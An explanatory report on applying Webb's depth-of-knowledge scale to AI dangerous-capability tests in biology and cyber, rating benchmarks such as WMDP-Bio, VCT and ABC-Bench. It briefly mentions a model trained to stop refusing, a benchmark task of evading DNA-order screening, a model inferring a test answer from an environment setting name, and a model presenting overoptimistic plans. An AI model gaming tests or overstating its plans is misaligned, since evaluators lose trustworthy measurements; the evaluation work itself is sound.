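# Rating the cognitive demand of dangerous-capability tasks on the depth-of-knowledge scale

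## What does the depth-of-knowledge scale measure, and how is an item rated?

Depth of knowledge (DOK) is a four-level scale for the kind of thinking that a school task or test question requires. Norman Webb, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed it in the late 1990s, and American states have used it since to check their exams. The levels are recall (level 1), use of a skill or concept (level 2), strategic thinking (level 3) and extended thinking (level 4). A rater can assign a level before anyone has taken the test, by reading the question, which test writers call an item, and working out what a person has to do mentally to answer it.

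AI developers now run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it alone, for example through biology, hacking or autonomous action. Some of these tests are multiple-choice quizzes and others are long practical tasks, so a common scale for the thinking they require would help anyone interpreting the scores. No published study appears to have rated a whole set of these tests on Webb's scale. Most of what researchers know about the scale comes from its use in schools, and some comes from studies that rated AI test items on similar scales.

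### The problem Webb set out to solve

By the mid-1990s, more than four-fifths of US states had written standards for what pupils should learn in mathematics and science, and many of them also ran a statewide test. Federal law called for the tests to match the standards. States checked the match by writing the standards and tests in sequence, asking experts, or coding both on a common grid, but none of these approaches came with specific criteria for a good match. Webb (1997), in *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education*, proposed twelve criteria, including depth-of-knowledge consistency. Under this criterion, a test should demand as much thinking from pupils as the standards do.

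His example was a national standard for grades 9 to 12, under which pupils should design and conduct a statistical experiment, then interpret and communicate the outcome. A test that gives pupils a finished data set to interpret covers the right topic but leaves out most of the work, and a check of topics alone would miss this.

Webb wanted to compare cognitive demand, the kind and amount of thinking that a correct answer requires. He related it to the number of connections between ideas that pupils have to make, the level of reasoning, and how far they have to monitor their own work. He wrote that researchers would ideally study which mental operations pupils actually use, but such studies are slow and expensive, so he relied on experts who read the wording of the standards and the items. A DOK level is therefore a judgement about an item, and it may not match the thinking that someone uses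 to answer it.

The 1997 criterion graded the match between standards and test as full, acceptable or insufficient. The later *Depth-of-Knowledge Levels for Four Content Areas* (Webb, 2002) gives numbered levels, with descriptions for language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. The science descriptions are the closest to the biology and computing tasks in dangerous-capability tests.

### The four levels in science

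Level 1, recall and reproduction, covers remembering a fact or term and carrying out a simple, familiar procedure. Webb includes using a well-known formula, following a recipe and performing "a clearly defined series of steps". He rates an item at level 1 if the knowledge needed to answer it automatically provides the answer, leaving the pupil nothing to figure out, and at level 2 or higher otherwise. Reading the temperature of a river off a thermometer is a level 1 task.

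At level 2, skills and concepts, the pupil has to make some decisions about how to approach the question. This level includes classifying, organising and comparing data, as well as choosing a procedure according to given criteria and then performing it. Webb's example is a pupil who takes the temperature of a river every day for a month and graphs the readings.

Level 3, strategic thinking, requires reasoning, planning and the use of evidence, and the demands are abstract. Typical work includes drawing conclusions from experimental data, solving non-routine problems and designing an investigation. For example, an item is at level 3 if a pupil receives a month of figures for temperature, rainfall and fish numbers in the river and has to argue whether temperature or rainfall better explains a fall in the fish. An item that has several acceptable answers and requires the pupil to justify one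 is usually level 3 too, though an item that needs only a word or two of explanation stays at level 2.

Level 4, extended thinking, requires the pupil to connect several ideas, within a subject or across subjects, and to select or devise one approach among many. The work will probably take an extended period. Webb's example is a study of the river that takes a number of variables into account. He also lists a complete investigation, in which the pupil specifies the problem, designs and carries out an experiment, analyses the data and forms conclusions.

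Webb warned reviewers that level 4 is rare or absent in most standardised tests, so in practice reviewers mainly distinguish levels 1, 2 and 3. One reason is the multiple-choice format. According to *Understanding Depth of Knowledge and Cognitive Complexity*, a Wisconsin guide for teachers, a multiple-choice item can reach level 4, but such an item is difficult to write because it would have to involve research and investigation, often over a long time.

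The distinction between levels 3 and 4 matters for any test of planning. In the science descriptions, designing an investigation is a level 3 activity and conducting one from start to finish is level 4. *An Inside Look at Webb's Depth of Knowledge*, an article for teachers by Webb and colleagues (2023), makes much the same distinction. Level 3 work fits into one sitting, while level 4 work is at least as complex and also needs extended time and repeated revision. The tutorial for the Wisconsin Center for Education Research's *Web Alignment Tool*, software for panels that use Webb's method, is less strict. In one of its level 4 examples, pupils design a statistical experiment and communicate the outcomes. The explanation includes applying a statistical model to data and interpreting the findings, so the rater evidently took the design to include doing the experiment. Raters could therefore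 place a task that ends with a written plan at either level unless they settle the point beforehand.

### How a rater assigns a level

A rater starts from what counts as a correct answer, which is the right option for a multiple-choice item and the scoring guide's description of good work for an open task. The rater then works up from level 1. An item is level 1 if knowing the relevant fact or procedure is enough to answer it, and level 2 if the solver has to make some choices but the problem is routine. It is level 3 if it requires reasoning from evidence or has no routine solution. It is level 4 if that reasoning has to continue through a long piece of work in which the solver chooses among approaches and connects results.

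**An item's level depends on more than its verb.** Webb wrote in 2002 that verbs such as "describe" and "explain" can belong to different levels, depending on what the pupil has to describe or explain. Interpreting a simple graph is level 2. Interpreting a complex one, where the pupil must decide which features matter and how to combine the information, is level 3. Webb became more critical of relying on verbs over time. In 1997 he had suggested that experts compare standards and tests by their verbs and the objects of those verbs, and the 2002 descriptions still list keywords for the lower levels. By 2023 Webb and his co-authors were criticising a popular chart that sorts verbs into levels, known to some teachers as the "wheel of misfortune". They pointed out that a child can identify the circle in a group of shapes, while an older pupil can identify a strategy for improving attendance from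 several sources of data. Project BUMP UP (2023), a programme at the University of Connecticut, explains that a DOK rating depends on the context and on what follows the verb, whereas the categories in Bloom's taxonomy, an older classification of learning, go with verbs.

**Several level 1 steps do not add up to level 2.** A summary sheet from Albuquerque Public Schools, *Webb’s Depth of Knowledge*, states this rule in almost those words. The science descriptions of 2002 support it less directly, by placing a clearly defined series of steps at level 1, and the 2023 article calls the correct execution of a multistep protocol a simple task. But Webb also wrote that a simple procedure "typically involves only one-step" and that the usual level 2 activities imply more than one, and the *Web Alignment Tool* tutorial describes level 2 with the phrase "two or more steps". The best way to reconcile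 these passages is to treat the number of steps as a hint. The level rises when the solver has to make a decision that the instructions do not make for them. A cook who follows a twenty-step recipe is working at level 1, but choosing a recipe to suit the ingredients in the cupboard is a level 2 task.

**Taking a long time does not make an item level 4** if the work is "only repetitive" and needs no significant conceptual understanding or higher-order thinking, as Webb states explicitly. For example, recording river temperatures for a month and graphing them is level 2. This is probably the most useful of Webb's rules for testing AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser), because an agent may issue hundreds of commands in a task that never requires a new idea.

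**The usual rule for an item that falls between two levels is to choose the higher one.** Webb's science descriptions don't include this rule. It comes from Karin Hess, an education consultant who adapted the scale for classroom use. *A Guide for Using Webb's Depth of Knowledge* (Hess, 2013) recommends treating the higher level as a "DOK ceiling". Her advice covers standards and teaching as well as tests, and she pairs it with lower-level work that leads pupils up to the ceiling. If a test reviewer applies the rule on its own, it will probably raise the ratings and make the test seem more demanding.

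The parts of an item can also differ in demand. Webb's *Web Alignment Tool* tutorial rates such an item by the highest demand that a pupil has to meet. One of its grade 8 examples asks pupils to solve a two-step linear equation, interpret the solution in context and verify the result. The tutorial places it at level 3 because of the interpretation, and says it would otherwise be level 2. Hess instead tells raters to choose the level of work that pupils are "most commonly required to perform" for a proficient answer. The two rules will seldom give different ratings for a short school item. But a long computing task with forty routine commands and one insight would be level 3 by its highest demand and level 1 by its most common demand. The highest demand is the better basis for the rating when a solver cannot finish without the insight.

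Panels of reviewers apply these rules. In September 2006, five people, including language-arts specialists and teachers, met for three days to compare the Illinois reading tests for grades 3 to 8 with the state's standards. According to the Illinois State Board of Education, the group agreed on a level for each standard and its more detailed benchmarks, while individual reviewers assigned levels to the test items. Webb had recommended in 1997 that expert reviews include at least five people, to cover the important perspectives and achieve some reliability.

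### Demand and difficulty

Difficulty is separate from DOK level. It is the rate at which a given group fails an item, and it can only be measured from results. *Difficulty and Cognitive Complexity* (Brophy, 2018), training material from the University of Florida, defines difficulty by the percentage of students who choose the correct answer. An item is easy if more than 70% get it right and hard if fewer than 40% do. A DOK rating describes what the item requires of a student, regardless of how many students can do it.

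The 2023 article opens with a question that it classes as difficult but not complex: what is the 37th digit of pi? Hardly anyone knows the answer, and a solver who may not use a calculator or look it up has nothing to work out. The article also gives the example "What does a fossa eat?", a very simple question that a person can't answer if they have never had the chance to learn about fossas. A task can also become harder at the same level because it takes more effort. The Los Angeles County Office of Education compares 4 + 4 with 4,678,895 + 9,578,885. Both are level 1 because they need only the rules of addition, although the long sum gives many more chances to make a mistake.

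An easy reasoning item might describe a pupil who keeps one bean plant on a warm windowsill and another in a cold, dark cupboard. The plant in the cupboard turns yellow, and the pupil concludes that darkness was the cause. Test-takers are asked what else could have caused it and how they would change the experiment to find out. To answer well, they have to notice the difference in temperature, connect it with the conclusion and propose a fairer comparison, which is level 3 work. If nine out of ten pupils in a class can do this, the item is easy for that class but still level 3.

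Complexity and difficulty often go together in school tests, and Webb and his co-authors say that complex tasks are likely to be difficult. But the causes of difficulty they list (effort, opportunity for error and opportunity to learn) do not all involve thinking. The failure rate also depends on who takes the test, so an item can be hard for people and easy for AI models.

Webb's method has a separate check, called source of challenge, for items whose main demand lies outside the skill the test is supposed to measure. His examples are cultural bias and specialised knowledge. Pupils may fail such an item even though they have the skill. Similarly, an AI model can fail a networking task because the answer box accepts only one obscure format. That failure adds to the item's measured difficulty but is not a reason to raise its depth-of-knowledge level.

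### From single items to a whole test

Once a panel has rated the standards and the items, it can compare them. *Webb Alignment Criteria* requires at least 50% of the items that correspond to an objective to be at or above that objective's DOK level. If the share is between 40% and 50%, the panel reports that the test "weakly" meets the criterion. Standards usually contain several objectives, each with its own level, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow when all the objectives have the same level.

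If a level 3 standard has 12 items on the test and five of them are rated at level 3 or above, the share is 5/12, or 42%, and consistency is weak. If the panel then re-rates two of the lower items at level 3, the share rises to 7/12, or 58%, and the test passes.

The figure of 50% comes from an argument about pass marks. Webb considers a test with six items on a standard, of which a pupil must answer four correctly. If three of the six are at or above the required level, then the pupil can collect at most three correct answers from the easier-rated items and needs at least one from the others. In general, if a test has *n* items, *h* of them at or above the level, and the pass mark is *p* correct answers, a pupil who passes must have answered at least *p* − (*n* − *h*) of the demanding items, or none if that number is negative. For the 12-item example this gives:

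| Correct answers needed to pass | Demanding items a passing pupil must answer, if 5 of 12 are demanding | The same, if 7 of 12 are demanding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |

With five demanding items and a pass mark of six, a pupil can pass the standard without doing any level 3 work. With six demanding items and the same pass mark, both figures are exactly one half, and a pupil can still pass on the six lower items alone. Webb calls 50% a conservative cutoff, but it guarantees that a pass includes level 3 work only when the pass mark or the share of demanding items is higher than that. Even then, a pupil may need only one correct answer at level 3, which is weak evidence that they can reason strategically.

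The 12-item test went from weak to acceptable because two ratings changed, while the wording, the answers and the pupils' scores stayed the same. The criterion is therefore sensitive to the panel's judgement, and independent raters do not always give an item the same level. Replacing items is a sounder way to fix a weak test than changing their ratings. In the Illinois review, the grade 7 reading test was weak on the literature goal because too many level 2 items addressed benchmarks that were mostly at level 3. The reviewers recommended changing at least two items to include more inference and analysis.

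The criterion has other limits. A standard at level 1 passes automatically, since no item can be below it. Against a level 3 standard, an item at level 1 counts the same as an item at level 2. In his 1997 version, Webb compared only the most demanding performance in the standards with the most demanding activity on the test for each topic, so a single good task could satisfy the criterion. The later count is stricter about most of the test but gives less weight to the one task that may come closest to the standard. The criterion also doesn't measure subject matter, which Webb's method assesses through separate criteria for the topics a test covers, the range of objectives within them and the balance among those objectives. The Kentucky Department of Education (2019) used Webb's refined version of the method on its state science test.

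### What an evaluator of AI systems would want from it

In dangerous-capability testing, a capability threshold corresponds to a curriculum standard. It is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Several large developers have published safety frameworks with such thresholds. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the practice. One threshold it describes is the ability to significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A suite corresponds to the state exam. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a collection of evaluations that together inform one decision about risk.

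The same mismatch that worried Webb can arise here. A threshold may describe planning and carrying out a project, which is level 4 on the school scale, while the suite consists largely of questions about facts, because those are easy to write and a computer can mark them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that automated evaluations, such as scientific knowledge benchmarks, run relatively quickly but often do not give full insight into what a model can do. Studies that involve human experts, or that measure how much a model helps novices, take longer but provide better evidence of real risk.

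An evaluator would use the scale to check the composition of the suite by rating the ability in the threshold, rating each item, and counting the items at each level. If a suite has 100 equally weighted items, 80 of them at level 1 (recall), a model that scores 80% may have answered every recall item and failed everything else. The score alone cannot distinguish that model from one with a more even record, but a decision-maker who sees the ratings would at least know to ask for the results at each level.

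The 50% rule is harder to transfer because it depends on a pass mark, whereas a safety decision often depends on expert judgement about several kinds of evidence. Without a pass mark, the share of demanding items is still a useful description, but there is no particular reason to set the cutoff at half. A threshold is also broader than a school objective. "Help a novice deploy a weapon" covers many activities, from looking up facts to solving unforeseen problems, and raters would have to divide it into parts before they could give it a level. For other reasons, Gekker and colleagues recommend a similar step, in which evaluators identify the specific capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker before setting a threshold for each.

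### Whose thinking counts

Every DOK rating depends on an assumed solver, the person the rater has in mind when judging what thinking an item requires. Webb's test for level 1 is whether knowledge automatically provides the answer, and a rater can't apply it without assuming a solver, because people know different things. In schools, the assumed solver is a typical pupil in the grade. Central Rivers AEA, an education agency in Iowa, tells raters in its guidelines to consider the conventional level of prior knowledge for the grade.

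The effect on ratings can be large. WCEPS, a Wisconsin organisation that offers training in the scale, puts solving a quadratic equation at level 1 "at higher grades" in its *Summary Definitions of Depth of Knowledge (Webb's DOK)* (2017). The task is routine for a pupil who has practised the formula, but it would be a real problem for a younger pupil who has never seen it. In one case from the Illinois ratings, the level instead rises with grade. A benchmark about answering "a literal or simple inference question" on the meaning of a passage has identical wording in grades 6 and 7, but the panel rated it level 2 in grade 6 and level 3 in grade 7. Harder passages in grade 7 could explain the difference, but so could inconsistency between ratings made on different days.

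Guides disagree about whether the grade should affect an item's level. The Los Angeles County Office of Education holds that the complexity of the content and the task determines the level, and that the grade does not. The disagreement is smaller than it seems if the Office is warning against changing a level because pupils find an item hard, which would confuse demand with difficulty. A rater still needs some idea of what the solver has already learned to tell a routine from a problem.

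Dangerous-capability tests have no school grade to define the assumed solver, which could be a novice, an expert or the AI model itself. The same item can correctly receive different ratings depending on the solver. In a harmless example, a laptop is connected to the office network but loads no web pages, and the solver has to find out why. An experienced technician recognises the pattern and runs the standard fix, which is level 1. A newcomer has to think of possible causes and devise ways to rule them out, which is level 3.

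The threat that a test addresses can narrow the choice of solver. Gekker and colleagues distinguish between AI that helps cybersecurity experts build weapons once available only to states and AI that lets developers with no security background build attack tools. Their worked example leaves general programming out of the list of critical capabilities because the attackers are software developers who already work at a power plant or similar site. A rater could assume for the same reason that the solver can program. If a threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, the natural choice is a novice, and the rating then indicates how much thinking a model would save that person by supplying the answer. If the solver is an expert, the rating indicates what the work demands of someone with the training.

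The model itself is the least workable choice of solver, because an outside rater seldom knows what was in its training data, whereas a teacher knows roughly what a class has covered. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model that was trained on a hacking task might reproduce the solution from memory. A level 3 item would then require only recall from that model. Raters can instead assume a human solver with a stated background and set of tools, which they can agree on before anyone runs the test.

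## Can the scale classify biology test items?

Raters could place most biology items on Webb's scale if they first agreed on who is assumed to be solving them. Anthropic has a threshold about people with basic technical backgrounds, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. A rater can therefore assume a biology graduate who has a textbook but has never done the laboratory work in question. For that graduate, common item types probably range from level 1 to level 3. The ratings are least certain for troubleshooting questions, which make up a large part of current biology testing.

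### Levels for the main types of item

WMDP-Bio, released in March 2024, is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions that subject experts wrote about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of factual knowledge related to biological risk, not a direct test of dangerous ability. At least three of the five sample questions printed in that paper ask for a single published fact. Such a question is level 1 even if few graduates know the answer, because there is nothing to work out. Questions about the most likely explanation of a result could be level 2 or 3. WMDP-Bio is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of leading models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI models in science, notes that several match or exceed experts on it.

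ProtocolQA asks the solver to find a mistake in a protocol, the written instructions for an experiment. The benchmark's makers changed or removed steps in published protocols, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The solver reads what happened when someone followed the flawed version and picks a correction from a list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a harder version in which the solver has to write the correction. Without the list, a graduate has to trace the bad result back to its cause, which is level 3. With the list, checking each option against the result may be enough, which is closer to level 2. A technician who runs the protocol every week would notice the missing step from memory.

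Troubleshooting questions also start from an experiment that has gone wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. The solver has to select every true statement and no false one. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench asks for short written answers instead. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols for the test that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. They then introduced an error into a step and described the failed outcome. Both tests look like level 3 for the graduate, who has to explain an unexpected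 result from incomplete evidence.

Gryphon Free Response, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, requires long written answers about five stages of a biological threat project. A model marks the answers against detailed rubrics. An item's level depends on what its rubric gives points for, not on the length of the answer. If the points are for naming facts, the solver needs only recall, and the item is level 1 however many facts it requires. If they are for justifying a choice between approaches, the item is level 3. The training results of Wallace and colleagues fit the first case slightly better. They trained an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to stop refusing and to use a web browser. It then beat experts on the long answers but still fell short of them at debugging protocols. Part of the gain came from the model no longer refusing, so the rubrics themselves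 would be better evidence.

Agent tasks are more varied. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, writing code for a liquid-handling robot, and designing sequences that get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The first two are level 2 because they rely on well-documented methods, and the solver chooses fragments, volumes and equipment to meet stated criteria. The screening task is level 3 because it has no published protocol, so the solver has to devise an approach. It falls short of level 4 because the work fits into one sitting, with human experts given at most five hours for each task.

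The models' results follow the same division. Liu and colleagues found that the models did best on the two documented tasks and worst on the screening task. The experts, however, did about as badly on the robot task as on the screening task, partly because of programming errors. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a trained biologist can clearly fail a level 2 task.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 scenarios that call for small changes to a protein. An agent can consult six prediction tools over up to four rounds before submitting its best candidates, which are scored against 187,695 laboratory measurements. Weighing evidence from several tools and revising a proposal is level 3 work. In another version, the model has one attempt and no tools. The level of that version is harder to determine, because a specialist could either remember a well-known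 variant or reason towards a new one and get the same score.

Across 15 models, the average DRYLAB-Bench score rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 with them. A score of zero is the average measured variant, and each point is one standard deviation. The tools may not account for the whole increase, since the agents also had extra rounds to revise their answers. A control run with extra rounds but no tools was too noisy to separate the two effects.

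Anthropic also uses two "long-form virology tasks", which are agent tasks despite the name. They require the end-to-end design of a complex process, so they come closer to level 4 than the other suites do. A task that ends with a plan is still level 3 under Webb's science descriptions, but the looser reading in the *Web Alignment Tool* tutorial could put it at level 4.

The table gives a typical level for each type of item, assuming the solver is the graduate. The GPT-6 Astra results come from OpenAI, and the screening result comes from Reflection AI, which tested only models that anyone can download. Marking rules differ between rows, so the scores are not comparable.

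| Suite | Size and format | Human reference | Recent model result | Typical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 questions with four options | Expert level | Several models at or above it | 1 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short answers | 54% (80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists) | GPT-6 Astra, 41.4% | 3 |
| VCT | 322 questions, select all true statements | 22.1% (mean of 36 virology experts) | GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% | 3, or 1 for rare facts |
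| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers on 52 protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists) | GPT-6 Astra, 48.4% | 3, or 1 for rare facts |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on five project stages | About 20% | Above experts after special training | 1 to 3, depending on the rubric |
| ABC-Bench, fragments and robot | Two agent tasks, up to 10 variants each | Means of 33% and 20% | Perfect scores by the best models | 2 |
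| ABC-Bench, screening | One agent task, up to 10 variants | Mean of 22% | Kimi K3, 46.2% | 3 |
| DRYLAB-Bench | 30 agent scenarios | Laboratory measurements, not people | 0.475 standard deviations above the average variant | 3 |

Refusals lower some of these scores. After adjusting for them, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.1% on VCT, 63.5% on TroubleshootingBench and 45.4% on ProtocolQA. SecureBio has since revised VCT. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 107 of them without images. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107, while the best model that Reflection AI tested scored 56.4%.

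### One failed experiment, three solvers

A harmless example shows how much an item's level can change. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a routine way to copy a chosen stretch of DNA. A machine repeatedly heats and cools a tube containing the sample, an enzyme and short pieces of DNA called primers. If the reaction works, the copies appear as a bright band on a gel. Laboratories usually also run a positive control (a sample they know should work) and a ladder (DNA fragments of known sizes).

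Suppose a school laboratory uses PCR to identify plants from their leaves. In one run, neither the leaf sample nor the positive control gives a band, but the ladder is clearly visible. The solver has to say where the fault probably lies and what to do next.

- **The graduate** has to reason from the evidence. The visible ladder suggests that the gel works. The control has failed too, so the fault is probably in something that both tubes shared, such as the enzyme mix or the machine settings. Repeating the control with a fresh mix would be a sensible test. This is level 3.
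- **A working technician** knows the pattern and the standard checks, but has to choose between them according to what happened that day. This is level 2.
- **A specialist** who has seen the pattern hundreds of times remembers the usual remedy, which is to make a new mix. This is level 1.

In a second item, the control works but a sample from a tea plant fails, although it contains plenty of DNA. The marking guide requires the solver to name the type of compound responsible. The answer is polyphenols, which are abundant in tea leaves and can block the enzyme. The graduate could work out that something in the leaf is interfering and test the idea by diluting the sample, but that reasoning would not produce the name. The item is level 1 for all three solvers, and most graduates would get it wrong. If the guide accepted "something in the leaf is blocking the reaction, so dilute it and try again",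 the item would be level 3 for the graduate.

A third item describes a laboratory where PCR fails about one day in five, with no pattern in the records. The solver must plan a series of comparisons to find the cause. Nobody can answer from memory because the cause depends on that laboratory, so the item is level 3 for the graduate, the technician and the specialist. If the solver also had to carry out the comparisons over several weeks and revise the plan as results came in, it would be level 4.

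### Reasoning or a rare fact?

VCT may contain both questions like the blank control and questions like the tea plant, and people who know the test well describe it differently. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) count it among tests of applied capability, which they say "move beyond static recall". SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes it among four "knowledge benchmarks", even though Marshall and colleagues are also at SecureBio. Wang and colleagues group it with WMDP-Bio as a test of whether a model has hazardous information.

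The same doubt applies to World-Class Bio, another SecureBio test. PhD-level biologists averaged below 14% on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. SecureBio says the test covers niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have, which suggests level 1. But Reflection AI describes questions that require interpreting experimental findings and combining ideas from several disciplines, which suggests level 3.

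A set of 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific is a clearer case. It covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners rarely write down. OpenAI intends some answers to be known only to people who have tried the protocol, and a solver might have to track down a paper's authors to find others. If the questions work as intended, the graduate can't reach the answers by reasoning, so the items are level 1 even though they are extremely difficult for an outsider. The most common expert answer is right on 80% of the questions. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct.

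A rater can settle many of these cases by trying to write out a chain of reasoning from the information in the item to the answer in the marking guide. The item is level 3 if the graduate could follow every step, and level 1 if a step depends on a fact that only experience provides. TroubleshootingBench probably has items at both levels. It is meant to cover errors that depend on practical experience, but a description of a failed result sometimes contains enough clues to identify the cause.

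An item rated level 1 can still matter for safety, because a missing fact can stop a novice just as a missing idea can. OpenAI chose its 60 questions from areas where tacit knowledge would be a bottleneck. Webb's source-of-challenge check can count specialised knowledge against a school item, but that knowledge may be what the evaluator wants to measure in a biology test for dangerous capabilities.

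Rating each item twice, once for the graduate and once for a specialist, would preserve more information than a single level. If an item is level 3 for the graduate but level 1 for the specialist, a model that answers it could spare a novice the reasoning that experience makes unnecessary. If it is level 1 for both, the model could supply a fact that the novice can't work out.

### When the options give away the answer

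A solver can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly without doing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option correctly answers 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then gave three language models the options without the questions. Each model chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 questions, or 32% of the set. Three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20 questions.

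Memorisation of the public test is unlikely to explain the result. The highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before WMDP-Bio appeared.

Shortcuts like these lower the level of thinking that an item requires. For example, a question may ask for the best explanation of a surprising result, with a correct option that is longer and more carefully worded than the others. One solver may reason through the evidence at level 3, while another uses a rule of thumb and picks the most carefully worded option. Both receive the same mark, so the item does not require level 3 thinking. Raters could check for this by trying to answer from the options alone before they read the question.

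O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, which left 868. One of their models, trained on unfiltered data, scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest. The remaining questions are better evidence of knowledge, but they are not necessarily more demanding, because a question about an obscure fact with four equally plausible options is still level 1.

They also tried having the model judge each answer separately, without seeing the others. This meant leaving out 197 questions that depend on seeing all the options, such as those that ask which option is best. Some of those questions may require comparing the options in earnest, so a format that prevents shortcuts can also remove some of the more demanding items.

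VCT leaves less room for guessing. A question with four statements has 16 possible selections, and one with ten has 1,024. But the all-or-nothing marking makes the test harder without raising its level. A solver who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get a four-statement question entirely right 66% of the time and a ten-statement question 35% of the time. This may partly explain why virology experts average only 22%.

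Agent tasks can have shortcuts too. In a protein-binding task that OpenAI has now retired, the solver had to find which of five candidates bind, without knowing how many did. Some early versions of a model inferred from the name of a setting in the test environment that only one did.

### Hands-on skill

Some experiments fail because of how a person handles the material. Two people can follow the same protocol and get different results because one of them mixes more gently or can tell by eye that the cells are unhealthy. TroubleshootingBench includes errors in physical steps like these, such as homogenising tissue (breaking it up evenly). The depth-of-knowledge scale applies to a question about such a step, because the solver answers it by thinking, but not to the physical skill of doing the step.

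It would be better to record hands-on skill separately from the depth-of-knowledge level. Webb includes simple, familiar procedures in level 1. If a rater put all physical work there, measuring water into a tube and injecting a single frog egg under a microscope could receive the same rating, although the second takes far more practice. Rating the injection at a higher level would also be misleading, because the extra practice trains the hands and eyes more than it adds reasoning.

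The omission matters because success on paper may not carry over to the laboratory. Marshall and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory protocols, some with help from models available in mid-2025. The help produced no statistically significant overall improvement, although it may have improved some steps. Many participants in both groups failed to complete the whole workflow, which made any effect harder to detect. The trial is therefore weak evidence that models do not help, but it shows that novices find the work difficult with or without them. A lack of hands-on skill is a plausible reason, and poor planning or simple mistakes could also have contributed.

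Automation can turn some of this skill into work that a rater can classify. Liu and colleagues had an OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write code for a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA in a real laboratory. A person told the model where the materials were, loaded the code and passed on any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. A rater can assign a depth-of-knowledge level to writing the code for a liquid transfer, but not to the manual skill a technician would otherwise need.

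### What a rating would reveal about a suite

The scale is most useful when a test's items are less demanding than its name suggests. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and Marshall and colleagues note that researchers have widely used WMDP-Bio as a proxy for malicious capability. A panel would probably rate most of its questions at level 1. Readers who saw that rating next to a high score would know the score was mainly evidence of recall.

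Newer suites would probably do better, but the result would depend heavily on the assumed solver. OpenAI reports four sets for its lower biology threshold, with 646 questions in total: VCT, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge set. If a panel rated every question in the first three sets level 3 for the graduate, 586 of the 646, or 91%, would be level 3. For a specialist, many of these questions would fall to level 1 or 2. A real panel would also find rare facts among the 586, so 91% is best read as an upper limit.

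None of the 646 questions would be level 4 for either solver, because none requires a long investigation. The full process of making a weapon would require extended work, so these questions leave a large part of the threat untested.

Expert reviews suggest that the short questions miss something important by not testing level 4 work. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 0.79 to 1.00 on the long-form virology tasks. Anthropic later asked experts to develop whole scenarios with Mythos 5.1. The experts judged the scenarios largely feasible and praised the model's literature reviews, but found weak strategic judgement, few new ideas and some quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The model tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when a user objected. Weak judgement and late revision would hurt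 performance most on level 4 work.

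## Can the scale classify cyber and autonomy tasks?

Cyber and autonomy tests take place entirely on computers, so a rater does not have to separate thinking from manual skill, as in biology. They also cover more of Webb's scale. Most written cyber questions in public benchmarks ask for facts and are level 1, while the longest practical tasks would take a professional days and are level 4. Webb's levels work fairly well for written questions and short practical tasks, but badly for the longest tasks, which differ greatly from one another but are all rated level 4 because the scale goes no higher.

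### Written questions

The closest published ratings of cyber questions use only two categories, knowledge-oriented and analytical. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) audited eight public cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions. Four language models labeled a sample of 2,155 questions drawn from all eight benchmarks, and the majority label decided each question's category. Four benchmarks (RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, MMLU-CS and SecBench) were more than 95% knowledge-oriented, and one, AthenaBench, was more than 95% analytical. The four knowledge-heavy benchmarks contain 31,261 questions, or 64% of the total, mainly because RedSage-Bench has 30,000.

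The instructions to the four models resemble Webb's. A question is knowledge-oriented if a single fact or definition answers it, which is almost the same as his test for level 1. A question is analytical if the solver has to read a scenario, a report or some code and infer or extract something from it. The instructions also warn that a multiple-choice format does not make a question knowledge-oriented.

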